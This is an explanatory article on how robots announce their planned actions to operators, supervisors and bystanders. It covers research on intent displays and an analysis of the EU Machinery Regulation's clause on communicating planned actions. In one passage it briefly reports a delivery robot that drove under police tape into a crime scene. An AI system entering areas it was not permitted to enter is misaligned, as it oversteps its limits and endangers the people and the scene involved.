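# How robots tell their operators what they are about to do, and what this does for supervision

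## What does it mean for a robot to communicate its planned actions?

An intent display is any signal a robot uses to communicate a planned action before starting it. It can be a spoken sentence, an arrow of light on the floor, a line of text on a tablet or a flashing lamp. It is meant to give people near the machine, or in charge of it, time to react. From 20 January 2027, a European Union rule will require this kind of communication to operators, meaning anyone who runs, sets up, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves the machine.

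Older industrial robots needed to communicate little about their planned actions. A welding arm on a car line repeats one path that an engineer wrote for it. Its operator soon learns the path, and after that needs little more than a fence and a lamp that signals "about to start". A robot that chooses its own actions is harder to predict, because the same command can produce different movements on different days, depending on what the sensors pick up. Amazon's Proteus, a low wheeled robot that moves carts around warehouses, is a current example. In June 2026 Amazon presented a version that takes orders in ordinary language. "It figures out the priority, the route, the timing," Scott Dresser, a vice president of Amazon Robotics, told the press, according to The Safety Mag's *Amazon launches worker robot that takes conversational instructions*, which adds that the machine was still in laboratory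 pilots. A worker who gives such an order knows what result to expect, but can't tell from the order which way the robot will go or when it will set off.

*Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (2022), a paper on software that adapts itself while running, lists what a person working with such software should be able to observe: its goals, current tasks, future intentions and progress, its reasons for adapting, and any limits on its ability to solve the problem. The paper pairs this observability with predictability, which helps to remove surprises. Much of the difficulty lies in deciding which of this information a given person needs at a given moment.

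### Intent as a plan in a control system

Some researchers take their definition of "intent" from psychology. *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues, 2026) adopts the American Psychological Association's definition, a prior decision to perform a goal-directed action. A robot's intent can be defined more plainly as what its control system currently plans to do next, which doesn't imply that the robot has a mind. The plan may be a route on a map, a list of actions or a path for the joints of an arm.

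Researchers use terms more loosely. *How to Communicate Robot Motion Intent* (Pascher, Schneegass and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 77 papers and found that "robot motion intent" lacked a clear definition. Other researchers had studied much the same thing under names such as "forthcoming operation" and "robot signaling system".

Two parts of the definition cause problems in practice. The word "currently" is a problem because a mobile robot may recompute its route whenever its sensors pick up something new, so an announcement can be accurate when it is sent and wrong by the time the robot moves. The definition also relies on the plan existing in a form that someone could display. A conventional planner stores a list of steps, but a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements, may produce only a short stretch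 of movement at a time, with no stored list.

### Six levels at which to describe a plan

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a warehouse robot with wheels and an arm is ordered to fetch a box from shelf C and bring it to a packing station. It usually goes through aisle 4, but at the entrance its camera detects a pallet across the floor, so its planning software computes another route through aisle 6. The operator could receive any or all of the following messages.

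| Level | Message to the operator | What she can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Next movement | "Reversing 2 metres, then turning right. Starts in 5 seconds." | Step out of the way |
| Next action | "Driving to shelf C through aisle 6." | Check that aisle 6 is fit to use |
| Whole task | "Fetching box 212 from shelf C for packing station 3." | Notice that it is the wrong box |
| Reason | "A pallet blocks aisle 4. Aisle 6 is the shortest open route." | Notice that the "pallet" is a loose sheet of plastic |
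| Confidence | "Aisle 6 is probably clear (80%). Last scan: 10 minutes ago." | Look before relying on the plan |
| Conditions for a change | "If aisle 6 is blocked too, the robot will stop and ask for a route." | Know when the robot will need her |

The five seconds in the first message are the lead time, the interval between the announcement of an action and its start.

More detail about a robot's low-level actions does not tell an operator what it is doing at a higher level. *Using Abstraction for Interpretable Robot Programs in Stochastic Domains* (2022) gives the example of a robot three metres from a wall that tries to drive one metre towards it. The first move has no effect and the second succeeds, but a noisy distance sensor leaves the robot's position uncertain. Later the robot backs away until its software determines that the wall is more than five metres away. The log records every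 step, but a reader would still struggle to tell what the robot was meant to achieve. The paper's solution is a second, higher-level description that hides the failed moves and sensor readings and shows a single action, going to a named location.

Communicating actions rather than movements helps only in part. In an experiment in *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025), participants saw a picture of a building with a robot in it and read the robot's plan, with one more action revealed at each step. The plans averaged about nine actions. At each step, participants had to pick the robot's goal from three candidates or say they did not know. This design rests on the assumption that people have to infer a robot's goal from its actions. An operator whose screen shows only "driving through aisle 6" has to do the same. She can see where the robot is going but may not know that it is after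 the wrong box.

Some systems therefore combine levels in one message. *CoRI* (2025) describes software for robots that bathe, shave or feed people. The software turns the planned motion into sentences about the task, the movement and what the person should do meanwhile. In a study with 16 participants, users understood the robot's intent better with these sentences than with a fixed script or with silence. The advice to the person is an instruction and falls outside the six levels, though it may be the most useful part for someone being shaved.

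The standard scheme for the upper levels comes from the US Army Research Laboratory. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, sort what an operator might see into three layers:

1. the machine's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions;
2. its reasoning, with the constraints that it took into account;
3. its projection of what will follow, including the likelihood of success and the uncertainty.

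Transparency in this sense is how far an operator can see a machine's plans, reasons and expected results. The first three rows of the table fall into the first layer, the reason into the second and the confidence into the third. The conditions for a change of plan don't fit clearly into any layer, though they are closest to the constraints in the second. They belong in the table because a robot is most likely to surprise someone when it changes its plan.

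An operator does not always need every level. Chen and colleagues point out that under time pressure, the proposed action and its likely outcome may be enough, without the reasoning. Each added level also gives the operator more to read, which they expect to raise workload. They do not expect transparency to make people trust a machine more. If the display shows that the robot is unreliable in narrow aisles, operators should trust it less there.

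### Future, present and past

Three similar messages about the blocked aisle serve different purposes. "Turning into aisle 6 in five seconds" announces a future action, which the operator can still prevent. "Stopped: obstacle ahead" reports a present state. "Took aisle 6 because a pallet blocked aisle 4" explains a past action, which may help her correct the settings for tomorrow but comes too late for today. Only the first is an intent display. Giving the reason before the turn would make it part of the plan message instead of an explanation of a past action.

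Pascher and colleagues draw the boundary differently. They count reports of state as a type of intent because a person can deduce future movements from them. If a screen marks the objects that the robot has detected, an operator who sees that one is unmarked can foresee a collision and take over. That is a fair argument for displaying the state, but the operator still has to make the deduction, and its accuracy depends on how well she knows the robot's behavior.

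A signal can report a robot's state without identifying the cause or what the robot will do next, as in the museum experiment by Schreiter and colleagues. Their wheeled robot had a strip of coloured lights. A yellow light sweeping along the strip signalled a turn, and a red light pulsing once a second signalled either an internal fault or an obstacle in the robot's path. An observer who understood the red light would know that the robot had a problem, but not whether to call a technician or move a box, or what the robot would do afterwards. When the same team used a small talking humanoid mounted on the base, the humanoid responded to an obstacle by saying that the way was blocked, asking for help and adding that the robot could not move until the way was clear. The last part concerns future action because it gives the condition on which the robot will start again.

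### Why foreseeing matters

The reason for preferring announcements to reports comes from the theory of situation awareness, which the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley set out in 1995. At the first of its three levels, a person perceives the relevant things around her. At the second she understands what they mean together for her goals, and at the third she foresees what will happen next. Scholtz (2002), in *Evaluation Methods for Human-System Performance of Intelligent Systems*, illustrates the levels with driving. A driver perceives the cars on every side, understands that one of them has just changed lanes or sped up, and judges how likely the car in front is to move into the far left lane. A turn signal on that car is one of the things that make this last judgement possible.

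In the warehouse, the operator perceives that the robot has stopped at aisle 4. She understands that a pallet is in the way and that the box will be late. To foresee the next minute, she also needs to know what the robot will do about the pallet. If the robot is pre-programmed, she can remember how it responds. But if it plans for itself, she could watch it closely, understand its situation perfectly and still guess wrong, because it could reasonably wait, call for help, push past or go round. An intent display shows her which of these the robot has chosen, much as a turn signal shows which way a car will turn.

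A robot's plan message gives the operator only part of what she needs to forecast what will happen. Suppose the robot plans to enter aisle 6 while two colleagues are restocking it. The operator has to combine the plan with her colleagues' position to recognize the hazard. She also has to notice the message. Scholtz cites research on pilots that traced 76% of errors in situation awareness to the first level, a failure to perceive needed information. If warehouse operators are at all like pilots in this, a good plan message will do little on a screen they aren't watching.

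Researchers can also measure foresight. In the usual method, which Scholtz describes, the experimenter freezes a simulated task, blanks the screen and asks the participant about the situation, including what is likely to happen next. Researchers can use the answers to judge whether a display improved the participant's foresight, separately from whether she liked it.

### Beside the robot, at its controls, or watching from afar

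What a person needs to foresee depends on her role. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three forms of teamwork by who makes the decisions: supervisory control, in which people oversee the robot and intervene; shared decision-making; and independent work on separate tasks with an exchange of information. Physical distance also matters, because it determines what a person can see without a display and how quickly a mistake can hurt her.

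Someone packing boxes next to the robot mostly needs to know its next movement a few seconds ahead, in a form she can take in without looking up for long. The robot's route to shelf C matters little to her unless it passes her table.

The operator of a single robot needs more information because she may change its settings, give it a new order or drive it by remote control. She needs to know the robot's next action and its task, and the reason for its plan whenever the plan differs from what she expected. She has time to read this information because she gives most of her attention to one machine.

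A supervisor watches over an autonomous machine, often from a distance, and steps in when needed. Scholtz compares the supervisor to a driving coach, who can pay less attention as the student improves and gives guidance only when a problem seems possible. Unlike the coach, the supervisor is not in the vehicle, and one supervisor may oversee many machines. Someone who only monitors drops "out of the loop", a difficulty that was already familiar in 2002. When a problem comes up, the system has to get her attention and bring her up to date before she can do anything useful.

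IBTimes UK's *'Who Knows?'* (2026) describes Briana Brager, who oversees robotic operations at an Amazon site in Tracy, California. She monitors the machines, coordinates the response when equipment stops or packages get stuck, and sends colleagues where they are needed. Much of that work starts after something has gone wrong. Advance notice of the robots' plans could in principle let someone in her job act earlier, but the volume of messages is an obstacle. Twelve robots that each announce a new action every 30 seconds would produce 24 messages a minute, almost none of which would need a response.

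Operators can also intervene too often. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) describes a 2022 comparison of fully autonomous robot teams with human-robot teams in search and rescue. Human intervention helped when it improved how the robots covered the area or got them through difficult terrain. At other times it was unnecessary or made things worse. A supervisor therefore needs to know enough of the robot's plan to tell when her judgement is better than the robot's and when to leave it alone.

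One way to reduce the load is to separate messages that only inform from those that require a choice. Mavridou and colleagues found both kinds among the 361 requirements they collected from standards, technical reports and research papers, and categorized them separately as status data, which keeps a person aware, and decision support, which prompts or directs a response. For the supervisor of twelve robots, "Taking aisle 6" can sit in a list until she looks at it, but "Two people in aisle 6. Proceed slowly or wait?" has to interrupt her early enough for her answer to make a difference.

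## What does the law require?

The European Union's rule on communicating planned actions is in *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, known as the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. It binds manufacturers directly in every member state, including companies that build machines for their own use. Amazon would therefore have to comply before using its new Proteus robot in a German warehouse, even if it never sold one.

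Many machines that choose their own actions fall outside the Regulation. It excludes type-approved road vehicles, aircraft, ships, tractors, machines built for the military or the police, and household appliances that other EU product laws cover. The robots it covers are mostly workplace machines, such as warehouse carriers, robot arms and construction machines. A robot already in service needs no new display unless someone changes its hardware or software so much that it needs significant new protective measures.

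### The clause, phrase by phrase

The rule is point (g) of section 1.1.6 in Annex III, which contains the "essential health and safety requirements" for machines. It requires certain machines to respond to people "adequately and appropriately" and to communicate their planned actions to operators.

The sentence begins with "where relevant" but gives no test of relevance. Presumably the manufacturer decides this through its risk assessment, and the clause is relevant if someone could be harmed, or work under strain, because they don't know what the machine will do next. A fenced robot arm that stops when the gate opens needs to announce little in normal operation, but it may need to announce more to a technician working inside the fence.

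The clause covers machines with "intended fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that are also "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". "Intended" rules out accidental changes, such as a gripper that wears loose. "Varying levels of autonomy" could describe one machine that switches between manual and autonomous modes, or a class of machines of which some are more autonomous than others. The second reading is more plausible, because the first would exclude robots that always run by themselves, whose operators need the information most.

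The clause lists words, gestures, facial expressions and body movement as ways a robot might respond to people. These are only examples, so a robot forklift does not need to make facial expressions. The duty to respond covers people other than operators, so a visitor in the warehouse may expect the robot to react to her properly, but the clause does not entitle her to know its plans.

The law describes planned actions with the phrase "such as what it is going to do and why". Of the six levels in the warehouse example, "what" could be the next movement, the next action or the whole task, and "why" is the reason. The phrase does not include the robot's confidence or the conditions under which it would change its plan. A manufacturer might argue that "such as" makes the reason optional too. The wording leaves room for that argument, but it is weak because "what" and "why" are the only two examples.

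The word "planned" means the message must come before the action, so a log that the operator reads afterwards would not be enough, but clause (g) doesn't specify how long before. Section 1.2.2 of the same annex is more precise. If neither the operator nor the machine can confirm that nobody is in the danger zone, the machine must give a warning before it starts, and the people exposed must have time to leave or to prevent the start. (For mobile machines this applies only to reversing.) Clause (g) doesn't require enough time for anyone to respond, so an announcement half a second before a turn would arguably satisfy its wording.

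The recipients are "operators", a word that the European Union uses broadly enough to cover both the engineer who configured the robot and the person who cleans its sensors. A message that makes sense to the engineer may mean nothing to the person who does the cleaning.

The final phrase, "in a comprehensible manner", comes without any measure of comprehension. Section 1.7.1.1 requires the information people need to control a machine to be unambiguous and easy to understand. There must also not be so much of it that it overloads the operator. A screen showing 24 route announcements a minute from twelve robots could break that rule even if each announcement were clear. Written and spoken information must be in a language that users easily understand, and each member state determines which language that is.

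### Does a model that no longer learns count?

Many robots with learned behaviour do not learn after they leave the factory. The developer trains a neural network, fixes its parameters and installs the same copy in every machine. Clause (g) applies to such a robot only if it has "self-evolving behaviour". The Regulation does not define the term, and Intertek (2025), a certification company, reports considerable debate about it among AI practitioners and lawyers.

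The ordinary meaning of the words favours a narrow reading, because something that evolves changes over time and a frozen network does not. Other parts of the annex support this reading. The manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards that might arise during the machine's life from an "intended evolution" of its behaviour, and section 1.2.1 covers settings and rules that a machine generates during its "learning phase". According to the recitals, where the European Union gives its reasons, the rules on outside assessment of safety software do not cover software "incapable of learning or evolving".

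But under the same recital, the exempt software must also be "programmed only to execute certain automated functions", which is an odd description of a network that learned its behaviour from millions of examples. Another recital justifies the stricter treatment of self-evolving safety systems by their "data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity", and a frozen network can have all four. The European Commission's *Draft standardisation request to the European Committee for Standardization* (2024) also equates high-risk AI in machinery with self-evolving safety systems that use machine learning, and makes no exception for models that have stopped learning. This evidence is not decisive, because the two recitals concern outside assessment rather than communication, and the draft was not an official position.

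The narrow reading is probably the better one on the wording alone, but it has an awkward result. A simple cart that adjusts its route preferences every night would have to explain its plans, while a humanoid that runs on a large frozen vision-language-action model would not. Yet the humanoid is harder for its operator to predict, and the fixed parameters don't help her.

Fewer robots may fall outside the clause than this suggests. Suppose the warehouse robot has a frozen network but keeps a record of blocked aisles, and after a week of pallets in aisle 4 it starts to prefer aisle 6. Its behaviour has changed through its own experience, so the clause may apply, since it covers behaviour or logic that is only "partially" self-evolving. A retrained network sent out as an update is a harder case, because the manufacturer, not the machine, changes the behaviour. A cautious manufacturer would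 treat all of these robots as covered, because adding a plan display during design costs much less than defending its absence after an accident.

### A rule about strain

The Regulation began as the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), published on 21 April that year. In 2020, a Commission report had found gaps in how product-safety law, including the 2006 directive, covered AI and robotics. The recitals of the final text describe machines that learn new actions, become more autonomous and may come to work in unstructured places such as construction sites.

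Clause (g), on communicating plans, was one response to such machines. The legislators placed it in section 1.1.6, "Ergonomics", which requires manufacturers to reduce the operator's discomfort, fatigue and physical and psychological stress to the minimum possible, "taking into account" seven principles. The other six include leaving enough space for the operator's body, avoiding a work rate set by the machine, and adapting the interface to its likely users. Clause (g) is new, but most of the other principles were already in the 2006 directive.

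Because of this placement, the clause's stated purpose is to reduce strain on the operator, such as that of working next to a machine that might turn at any moment. It doesn't say that she must be able to stop or change the plan she has just learned of. Other sections require stop controls, but nothing links them to the announcement. The manufacturer must minimise strain, but the phrase "taking into account" means it only has to weigh the seven principles in doing so.

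The principle two places above clause (g) is "avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". It conflicts with one obvious use of an intent display, in which the robot shows every plan and relies on a person to catch the bad ones. That person would have to read a long series of correct plans closely to catch the occasional wrong one. Interrupting her only for unusual plans would fit both this principle and clause (g) better, if the robot can identify which plans are unusual.

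A manufacturer also cannot use a plan message in place of other protection. Section 1.1.2 requires manufacturers to first design out the hazard, then add protective measures against what remains, and only then inform users of any remaining risks. A robot that announces "turning into aisle 6" still needs a way to avoid hitting anyone there.

### Limits on the duty, and who checks it

Three general principles at the start of the annex govern all these requirements. The manufacturer must first carry out a risk assessment. A requirement applies only if the corresponding hazard exists when people use the machine under the conditions the manufacturer foresaw, or in foreseeable abnormal situations. The hazard under clause (g) could be stress as well as a collision, so a manufacturer can't dismiss the clause merely because its robot is too light to injure anyone.

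Under the third principle, the requirements are mandatory, but where the state of the art does not allow a manufacturer to meet an objective, the manufacturer must come as close to it as possible. The European Union adds in a recital that technical and economic considerations also count, and that the relevant state of the art is that at the time of construction.

This matters most for the word "why". A conventional route planner can report that aisle 4 was blocked and that aisle 6 was the shortest open route, because it computed that. A vision-language-action model may have no explicit reason to report, and its manufacturer could argue that a reliable explanation is beyond the state of the art. Even if that is right, the manufacturer is not excused from the rest, since it could still display the instruction the robot is carrying out and the next short stretch of movement. The excuse also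 weakens over time, because a robot built in 2029 has to meet the state of the art in that year.

For most robots, nobody outside the company will check the messages before sale. However, an independent body must assess a machine-learning system if its behaviour is self-evolving and it ensures a safety function. If the warehouse robot uses learned software to choose its route but a conventional laser scanner to stop its wheels near a person, the learned software probably ensures no safety function. The manufacturer then judges for itself whether the robot's plans are comprehensible, and declares that the machine meets the legal requirements. National authorities can challenge that declaration later.

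These rules also give the operator no access to the robot's records. Section 1.2.1 requires self-evolving machines to allow data on their safety software's safety-related decisions to be recorded, and the data must be kept for a year. But the data may be used only to demonstrate conformity to a national authority that makes a reasoned request. An operator who wants to know why the robot took aisle 6 has to rely on what it displayed.

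### The supervisor's separate rules

The 2006 directive assumed that a driver or operator was responsible for a machine's movement. The European Union has now added a "supervisory function" for mobile machines that travel and work without constant human involvement. It lets a person watch the machine from a distance, and not necessarily all the time. Sections 3.1.1 and 3.2.4 set out this function, which differs from clause (g) in nearly every respect.

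| | Planned actions, 1.1.6(g) | Supervisory function, 3.2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | Self-evolving machines, mobile or not | Autonomous mobile machines, self-evolving or not |
| Recipient | Operators | The supervisor |
| Content | What the machine will do and why | Its operation, movement and safe positioning, with alerts |
| Time | Before the action | The present, plus impending danger |
| Permitted response | Not specified | Stop, start, or move to a safe position and state |

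The supervisor must receive enough information for a "complete and accurate view" of the machine's operation, movement and position in its area. She must also get an alert when an unforeseen or dangerous situation that requires her to intervene has arisen or is about to. The machine must not be able to run if the supervisory function is switched off.

An alert to impending danger involves some prediction, but it differs from a display of plans because the machine sends it only when it detects that something is wrong. Suppose the two colleagues restocking aisle 6 are behind a stack of boxes, where the robot's sensors don't reach. The software registers the route as clear, so it sends no alert. A supervisor who knew about the restocking and saw "driving to shelf C through aisle 6" could stop the robot before it turned. If she saw only its position on a map, she would not learn that it was entering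 the aisle until it was already there.

Section 3.2.4 does not expressly require a manufacturer to show a machine's plans to the supervisor, though it does not forbid it. One could argue that a "complete" view of a machine's operation includes what it will do next, but the legislators asked for plans in clause (g) and chose other words here.

The list of permitted orders is short, and the supervisor may give them only while she can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or through cameras, and its protective devices are working. If the robot asked, "Two people in aisle 6. Proceed slowly or wait?", she could answer "wait", which amounts to a stop, but "proceed slowly" is not on the list. The machine must also perform its safety functions by itself, whatever she orders. Her role is to halt the robot as a backup, not to improve its plans. A plan display would still be worth having,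 because it could let her halt the robot before a bad action instead of during it.

### Is a supervisor an operator?

Under clause (g), only operators must be told a machine's plans, so the clause covers supervisors only if they count as operators. The definitions suggest that they don't. A driver is "an operator responsible for the movement" of a machine, while a supervisor is "a person responsible for the supervision" of autonomous mobile machinery. The two definitions are a few lines apart in section 3.1.1, so the change from "operator" to "person" looks deliberate. The list of activities that make someone an operator also doesn't include watching.

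But that list includes operating and moving a machine, and the supervisor may start the robot remotely or send it to a safe position. She could hardly do either without operating or moving it. The special rules for mobile machines supplement the general chapter, so clause (g) still applies and a manufacturer has to meet both sets of rules.

The more convincing view is that a supervisor is an operator when she gives such orders, and perhaps not when she only receives information. That distinction is of little use to a designer, because the same person sits at the same screen in both cases and needs to know the plan before she presses "start". A manufacturer who wants to be sure of complying would therefore show plans to supervisors too. No court has decided whether supervisors are operators, because the rule does not apply yet.

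### Guidance and standards in December 2026

Seven weeks before the Regulation applies, manufacturers have little official help with clause (g). A group of experts from national authorities, industry, trade unions and other bodies is drafting the Commission's guide in five sub-groups. *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, in which the consultancy IBF Solutions tracks this work, lists four chapters that the group endorsed on 5 November 2026. They cover protection against corruption of software and data, seating and restraints, vibrations, and overhead power lines.

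Ergonomics is not among them. The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group (2025) had assigned it to the first sub-group, but the Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) recorded no progress on it. The report noted a "wide variety of positions" on AI safety functions, and work on autonomous mobile machines had not begun. By October, drafts on both subjects existed but were unfinished, according to IBF Solutions.

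Even a complete guide would not settle what "self-evolving" means, because the guide will not be binding. Commission officials confirmed this, according to the minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). In a dispute over seat belts at that meeting, member states warned that courts would follow the legal text whatever the guide contained.

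Harmonised standards are technical standards that European bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has cited one in the EU's Official Journal, a machine that complies with it is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. Manufacturers may choose another solution, but they then have to show that the machine meets those requirements.

When the expert group met in April 2026, the review of about 670 existing standards was nearly complete, but no standards had yet been cited under the new Regulation. The Commission intended to restrict the citation of older standards that do not cover a new requirement, such as AI safety. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an August article from a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe, notes that harmonised standards on AI under the Regulation were not yet available.

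Clause (g) does not seem to have been a priority. The Commission's 2024 draft request to the standards bodies named ten new requirements, including seat-belt reminders and, from the same ergonomics section as clause (g), the avoidance of demanding postures, but not the communication of planned actions. The Commission adopted the final request in January 2025. In *Signed, sealed, delivered*, an article from CEN-CENELEC, the European Trade Union Confederation welcomed the request's coverage of human-system interaction, psychological stress and cognitive workload. That coverage could well lead to a standard for plan messages. A new template will require every standard to list all the essential requirements, so manufacturers should be able to see whether a standard covers clause (g).

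Many robot makers will look first to ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, which was revised in 2025. But following it does not by itself establish compliance with clause (g). The legal presumption of compliance applies only if the standard is cited under the Regulation, and only to the requirements the standard covers.

IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, is more relevant. It grades transparency from 0 to 5, separately for users, bystanders, accident investigators and other groups. At the middle of the scale for users, they can ask the system to explain what it has just done, and one level higher they can ask what it would do in a hypothetical situation. This is more specific than clause (g) about the form of an explanation. But both features work only when the user asks, and an operator who doesn't expect the robot to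 turn has no reason to ask about it.

The duty to tell operators about planned actions may not exist outside the EU. In Great Britain, the Department for Business and Trade's *Notice of Publication 0139/26* (2026) still listed standards under the 2008 machinery regulations in August. Those regulations follow the old EU directive, which has a principle about lengthy monitoring but none about planned actions.

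### What the 2026 amendment moved

Until this summer, some robots were due to come under a second set of transparency rules, in the EU's AI Act of 2024. The Act imposes duties on "high-risk" AI systems, including AI used as a safety component in products that need outside assessment. Article 13 requires such a system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it properly. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively, which includes understanding its limits, resisting the tendency to rely on it too much, and being able to override or stop it. Neither article requires advance notice of actions, but Article 14 describes the supervisor's task more fully than anything in the Machinery Regulation.

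*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, changed this by moving machinery from one list in the AI Act to another. Most of the Act, including Articles 13 and 14, does not apply directly to products on the second list. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that the Commission adopts itself, subject to objection by Parliament or the member states. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's own duties for AI in products also begin, a year later than originally planned. Until machinery standards on AI are available, manufacturers may use the AI Act's standards to show that a high-risk system conforms.

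The argument for the move is that it simplifies the rules. A machine with an AI-based anti-collision system would have fallen under two laws with overlapping demands. EUROGIP explains that the manufacturer should no longer need separate conformity assessments for the AI component and the whole machine. The legislators also insisted that the level of protection stay consistent with the AI Act. In EUROGIP's view, the aim was to reorganise the obligations without removing them, but the real effect depends on what the delegated acts contain.

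That uncertainty gives the workers' side one reason to object, since a known text has been replaced by one not yet written. Another is that Article 26 is missing from the list of AI Act provisions that the Commission has to carry over, which covers design requirements, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. Article 26 would have required an employer to assign oversight of a high-risk system to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to inform workers before using the system. The Machinery Regulation is addressed to those who make and sell machines, so it has no obvious place for such duties. Employers still have general obligations under workplace-safety law, but a manufacturer can supply an excellent plan display without any guarantee that the person using it has the authority to stop the robot.

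The amendment may change little for the robot in aisle 6. Its learned route planner was probably not high-risk to begin with, and the European Union has now clarified that AI intended solely for automation or better performance does not serve a safety function. Clause (g) covers the machine's behaviour in general, not only its safety functions. If the behaviour of warehouse and factory robots counts as self-evolving, clause (g) may be the only EU rule that requires advance notice of what many of them will do.

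## How does informing an operator differ from signalling to bystanders?

Bystanders are people near a robot, such as visitors, shoppers and pedestrians, who have no part in its task and no authority over it. They need less information than an operator, but they must understand it without training, often within a second or two. The EU rule on planned actions covers only operators, although a visitor to a warehouse may come closer to the robot than its operator does.

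Suppose a visitor is walking along aisle 6 when the robot turns into it. She doesn't know the building, what the robot is for or how quickly it can stop. She can only step aside, wait or turn back. To choose, she needs to know where the robot will go in the next few metres and whether its sensors have detected her. The box number and the news about the pallet in aisle 4 don't help her.

The operator knows the robot's orders and usual routes, and she can stop it, redirect it or change its settings. She can therefore use information that would only distract a bystander, such as the robot's task, the reason for a detour and how uncertain its plan is. She also needs a way to intervene, because if she can read the plan but can't change it, she is in much the same position as a bystander.

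### Whom researchers have designed signals for

The review by Pascher and colleagues gives the best overview of who is supposed to receive such signals. It sorts 172 signals from 77 papers by the recipient's role and by type. Of these signals, 93 announce motion, which includes both the robot's own movements and what it is about to do to the objects around it. Another 39 report a state, such as a fault or the objects the robot has detected, 27 give an instruction, such as a request to open a door, and 13 only draw attention.

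| Role | Relation to the robot | Papers | Signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborator | Works with it on the same task | 18 | 37 |
| Observer | Watches over its task, ready to take control | 47 | 94 |
| Coworker | Works beside it on a separate task | 6 | 18 |
| Bystander | Shares its space but not its task or goal | 17 | 23 |

(The papers add up to more than 77 because some fall under several roles.)

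The count probably overstates how much supervision has been studied. It makes supervision look like the best-studied case by far, because an "observer" here is roughly a supervisor. But one study that the review cites as an example of the observer role, *Hey Robot, Which Way Are You Going?* (Hetherington, Croft and Van der Loos, 2021), tested signals for pedestrians, and its participants watched videos and had no control over the robot. The line between coworkers and bystanders is also unclear, since the review uses the same study of a robotic forklift to illustrate both.

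The role of operator is missing from these studies. Pascher and colleagues suggest this is because nobody in them steered a robot by hand, but the EU's definition of an operator is much wider. None of the four roles describes a technician who cleans or repairs the machine, although she may have her hands inside it when it starts to move. Nearly all the papers studied one person in one role, so there is little evidence on what happens when people in different roles see the same signal.

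### Getting attention first

Someone watching the robot sees a floor arrow as soon as it appears, but a packer with her back turned may not look round until it has gone. People busy with something else therefore need a signal that makes them look before the one that shows what the robot will do. This lengthens the lead time, since the packer has to hear a tone, find the robot, read the arrow and then move.

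Pascher and colleagues' review includes examples such as a robot that sounds an alert when it detects a possible collision, and an assistive robot for deaf people that gently bumps into its user. They found little evidence on when a robot needs to call for attention before announcing a movement.

In the field study *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a small delivery robot on a university campus signalled to passers-by for help and rarely got it. Researchers secretly controlled the robot and stopped it at a puddle full of leaves, as if it could not determine whether to cross. A pair of binocular-like lenses then flipped open, and anyone who bent down to look through them saw a picture of the puddle and a request for help. The trial lasted 15.5 hours across three sites. The team's traffic counts imply that people walked past about 13,000 times, but someone helped on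 only 29 occasions.

Most people never noticed the robot. After some days the researchers added a waving flag, which made little difference, and later a two-note beep, which drew more glances but not significantly more help. The team interviewed 21 people who had noticed the robot and walked on. Nine had not realised that it needed anything, and three described the beep as a warning not to bump into it. Another nine understood that it was in difficulty but left it alone, mostly because it was someone else's property. One of them took the flag for a message to the operator, assuming that it was summoning university staff.

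The study also suggests that bystanders, as well as operators, may need to know when a robot is uncertain. On 27 of the 29 occasions, people read about the robot's uncertainty and then helped, usually by telling it to go ahead. Nothing depended on their answers, because a researcher was driving the robot. On a real street, it would matter whether an answer was treated as information or as permission. Yu and colleagues mention a delivery robot that drove under police tape into a crime scene in 2022. A passer-by could have told that robot what the tape was, but had no authority to let it through. A bystander's answer is useful evidence about a puddle or a strip of tape, but someone responsible for the robot should decide what it does.

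### What pedestrians understand

Hetherington and colleagues compared two ways of showing pedestrians where a robot will go. Their robot, about as tall as an adult, drove round an obstacle to a junction, paused for five seconds, and then turned left or went straight on. It either projected a green arrow onto the floor or flashed orange lights on its sides, like a car's turn signals. Either signal could show the robot's immediate path, its next waypoint, or one and then the other. In an online survey, 229 people watched videos of the robot with these signals and with none, and rated them on five-point scales. The researchers averaged six of the ratings, including clarity, comfort and liking, into a score for social acceptability.

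When the robot turned, the arrows scored 0.9 points higher than no signal and the lights 0.7 points higher. When it went straight, the arrows scored a full point higher than no signal, but the lights scored almost the same. This is unsurprising because turn lights have little to show on a straight course, and a stranger can't tell whether an unlit lamp means the robot is going straight or the lamp is broken. Arrows worked best for the immediate path and lights for the next waypoint. In pilot tests, people did better with a waypoint they could see than with a distant one, which fits the idea that pedestrians care about the next few metres.

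These scores measure what people thought of the signals. Nobody had to get out of a robot's way, and the researchers concede that sunlight or obstacles could hide a projected arrow. Signals may also seem clearer on video than in person. When Schreiter and colleagues showed similar messages to 97 people online and 139 museum visitors, the average share of correct interpretations was 65% online and 35% in the museum. Across both groups, only 33% of answers identified the sweeping yellow light as a turn signal, compared with 77% when the humanoid turned its head, pointed and spoke. People recognised the red error light in 77% of cases, probably because red means trouble on many other machines.

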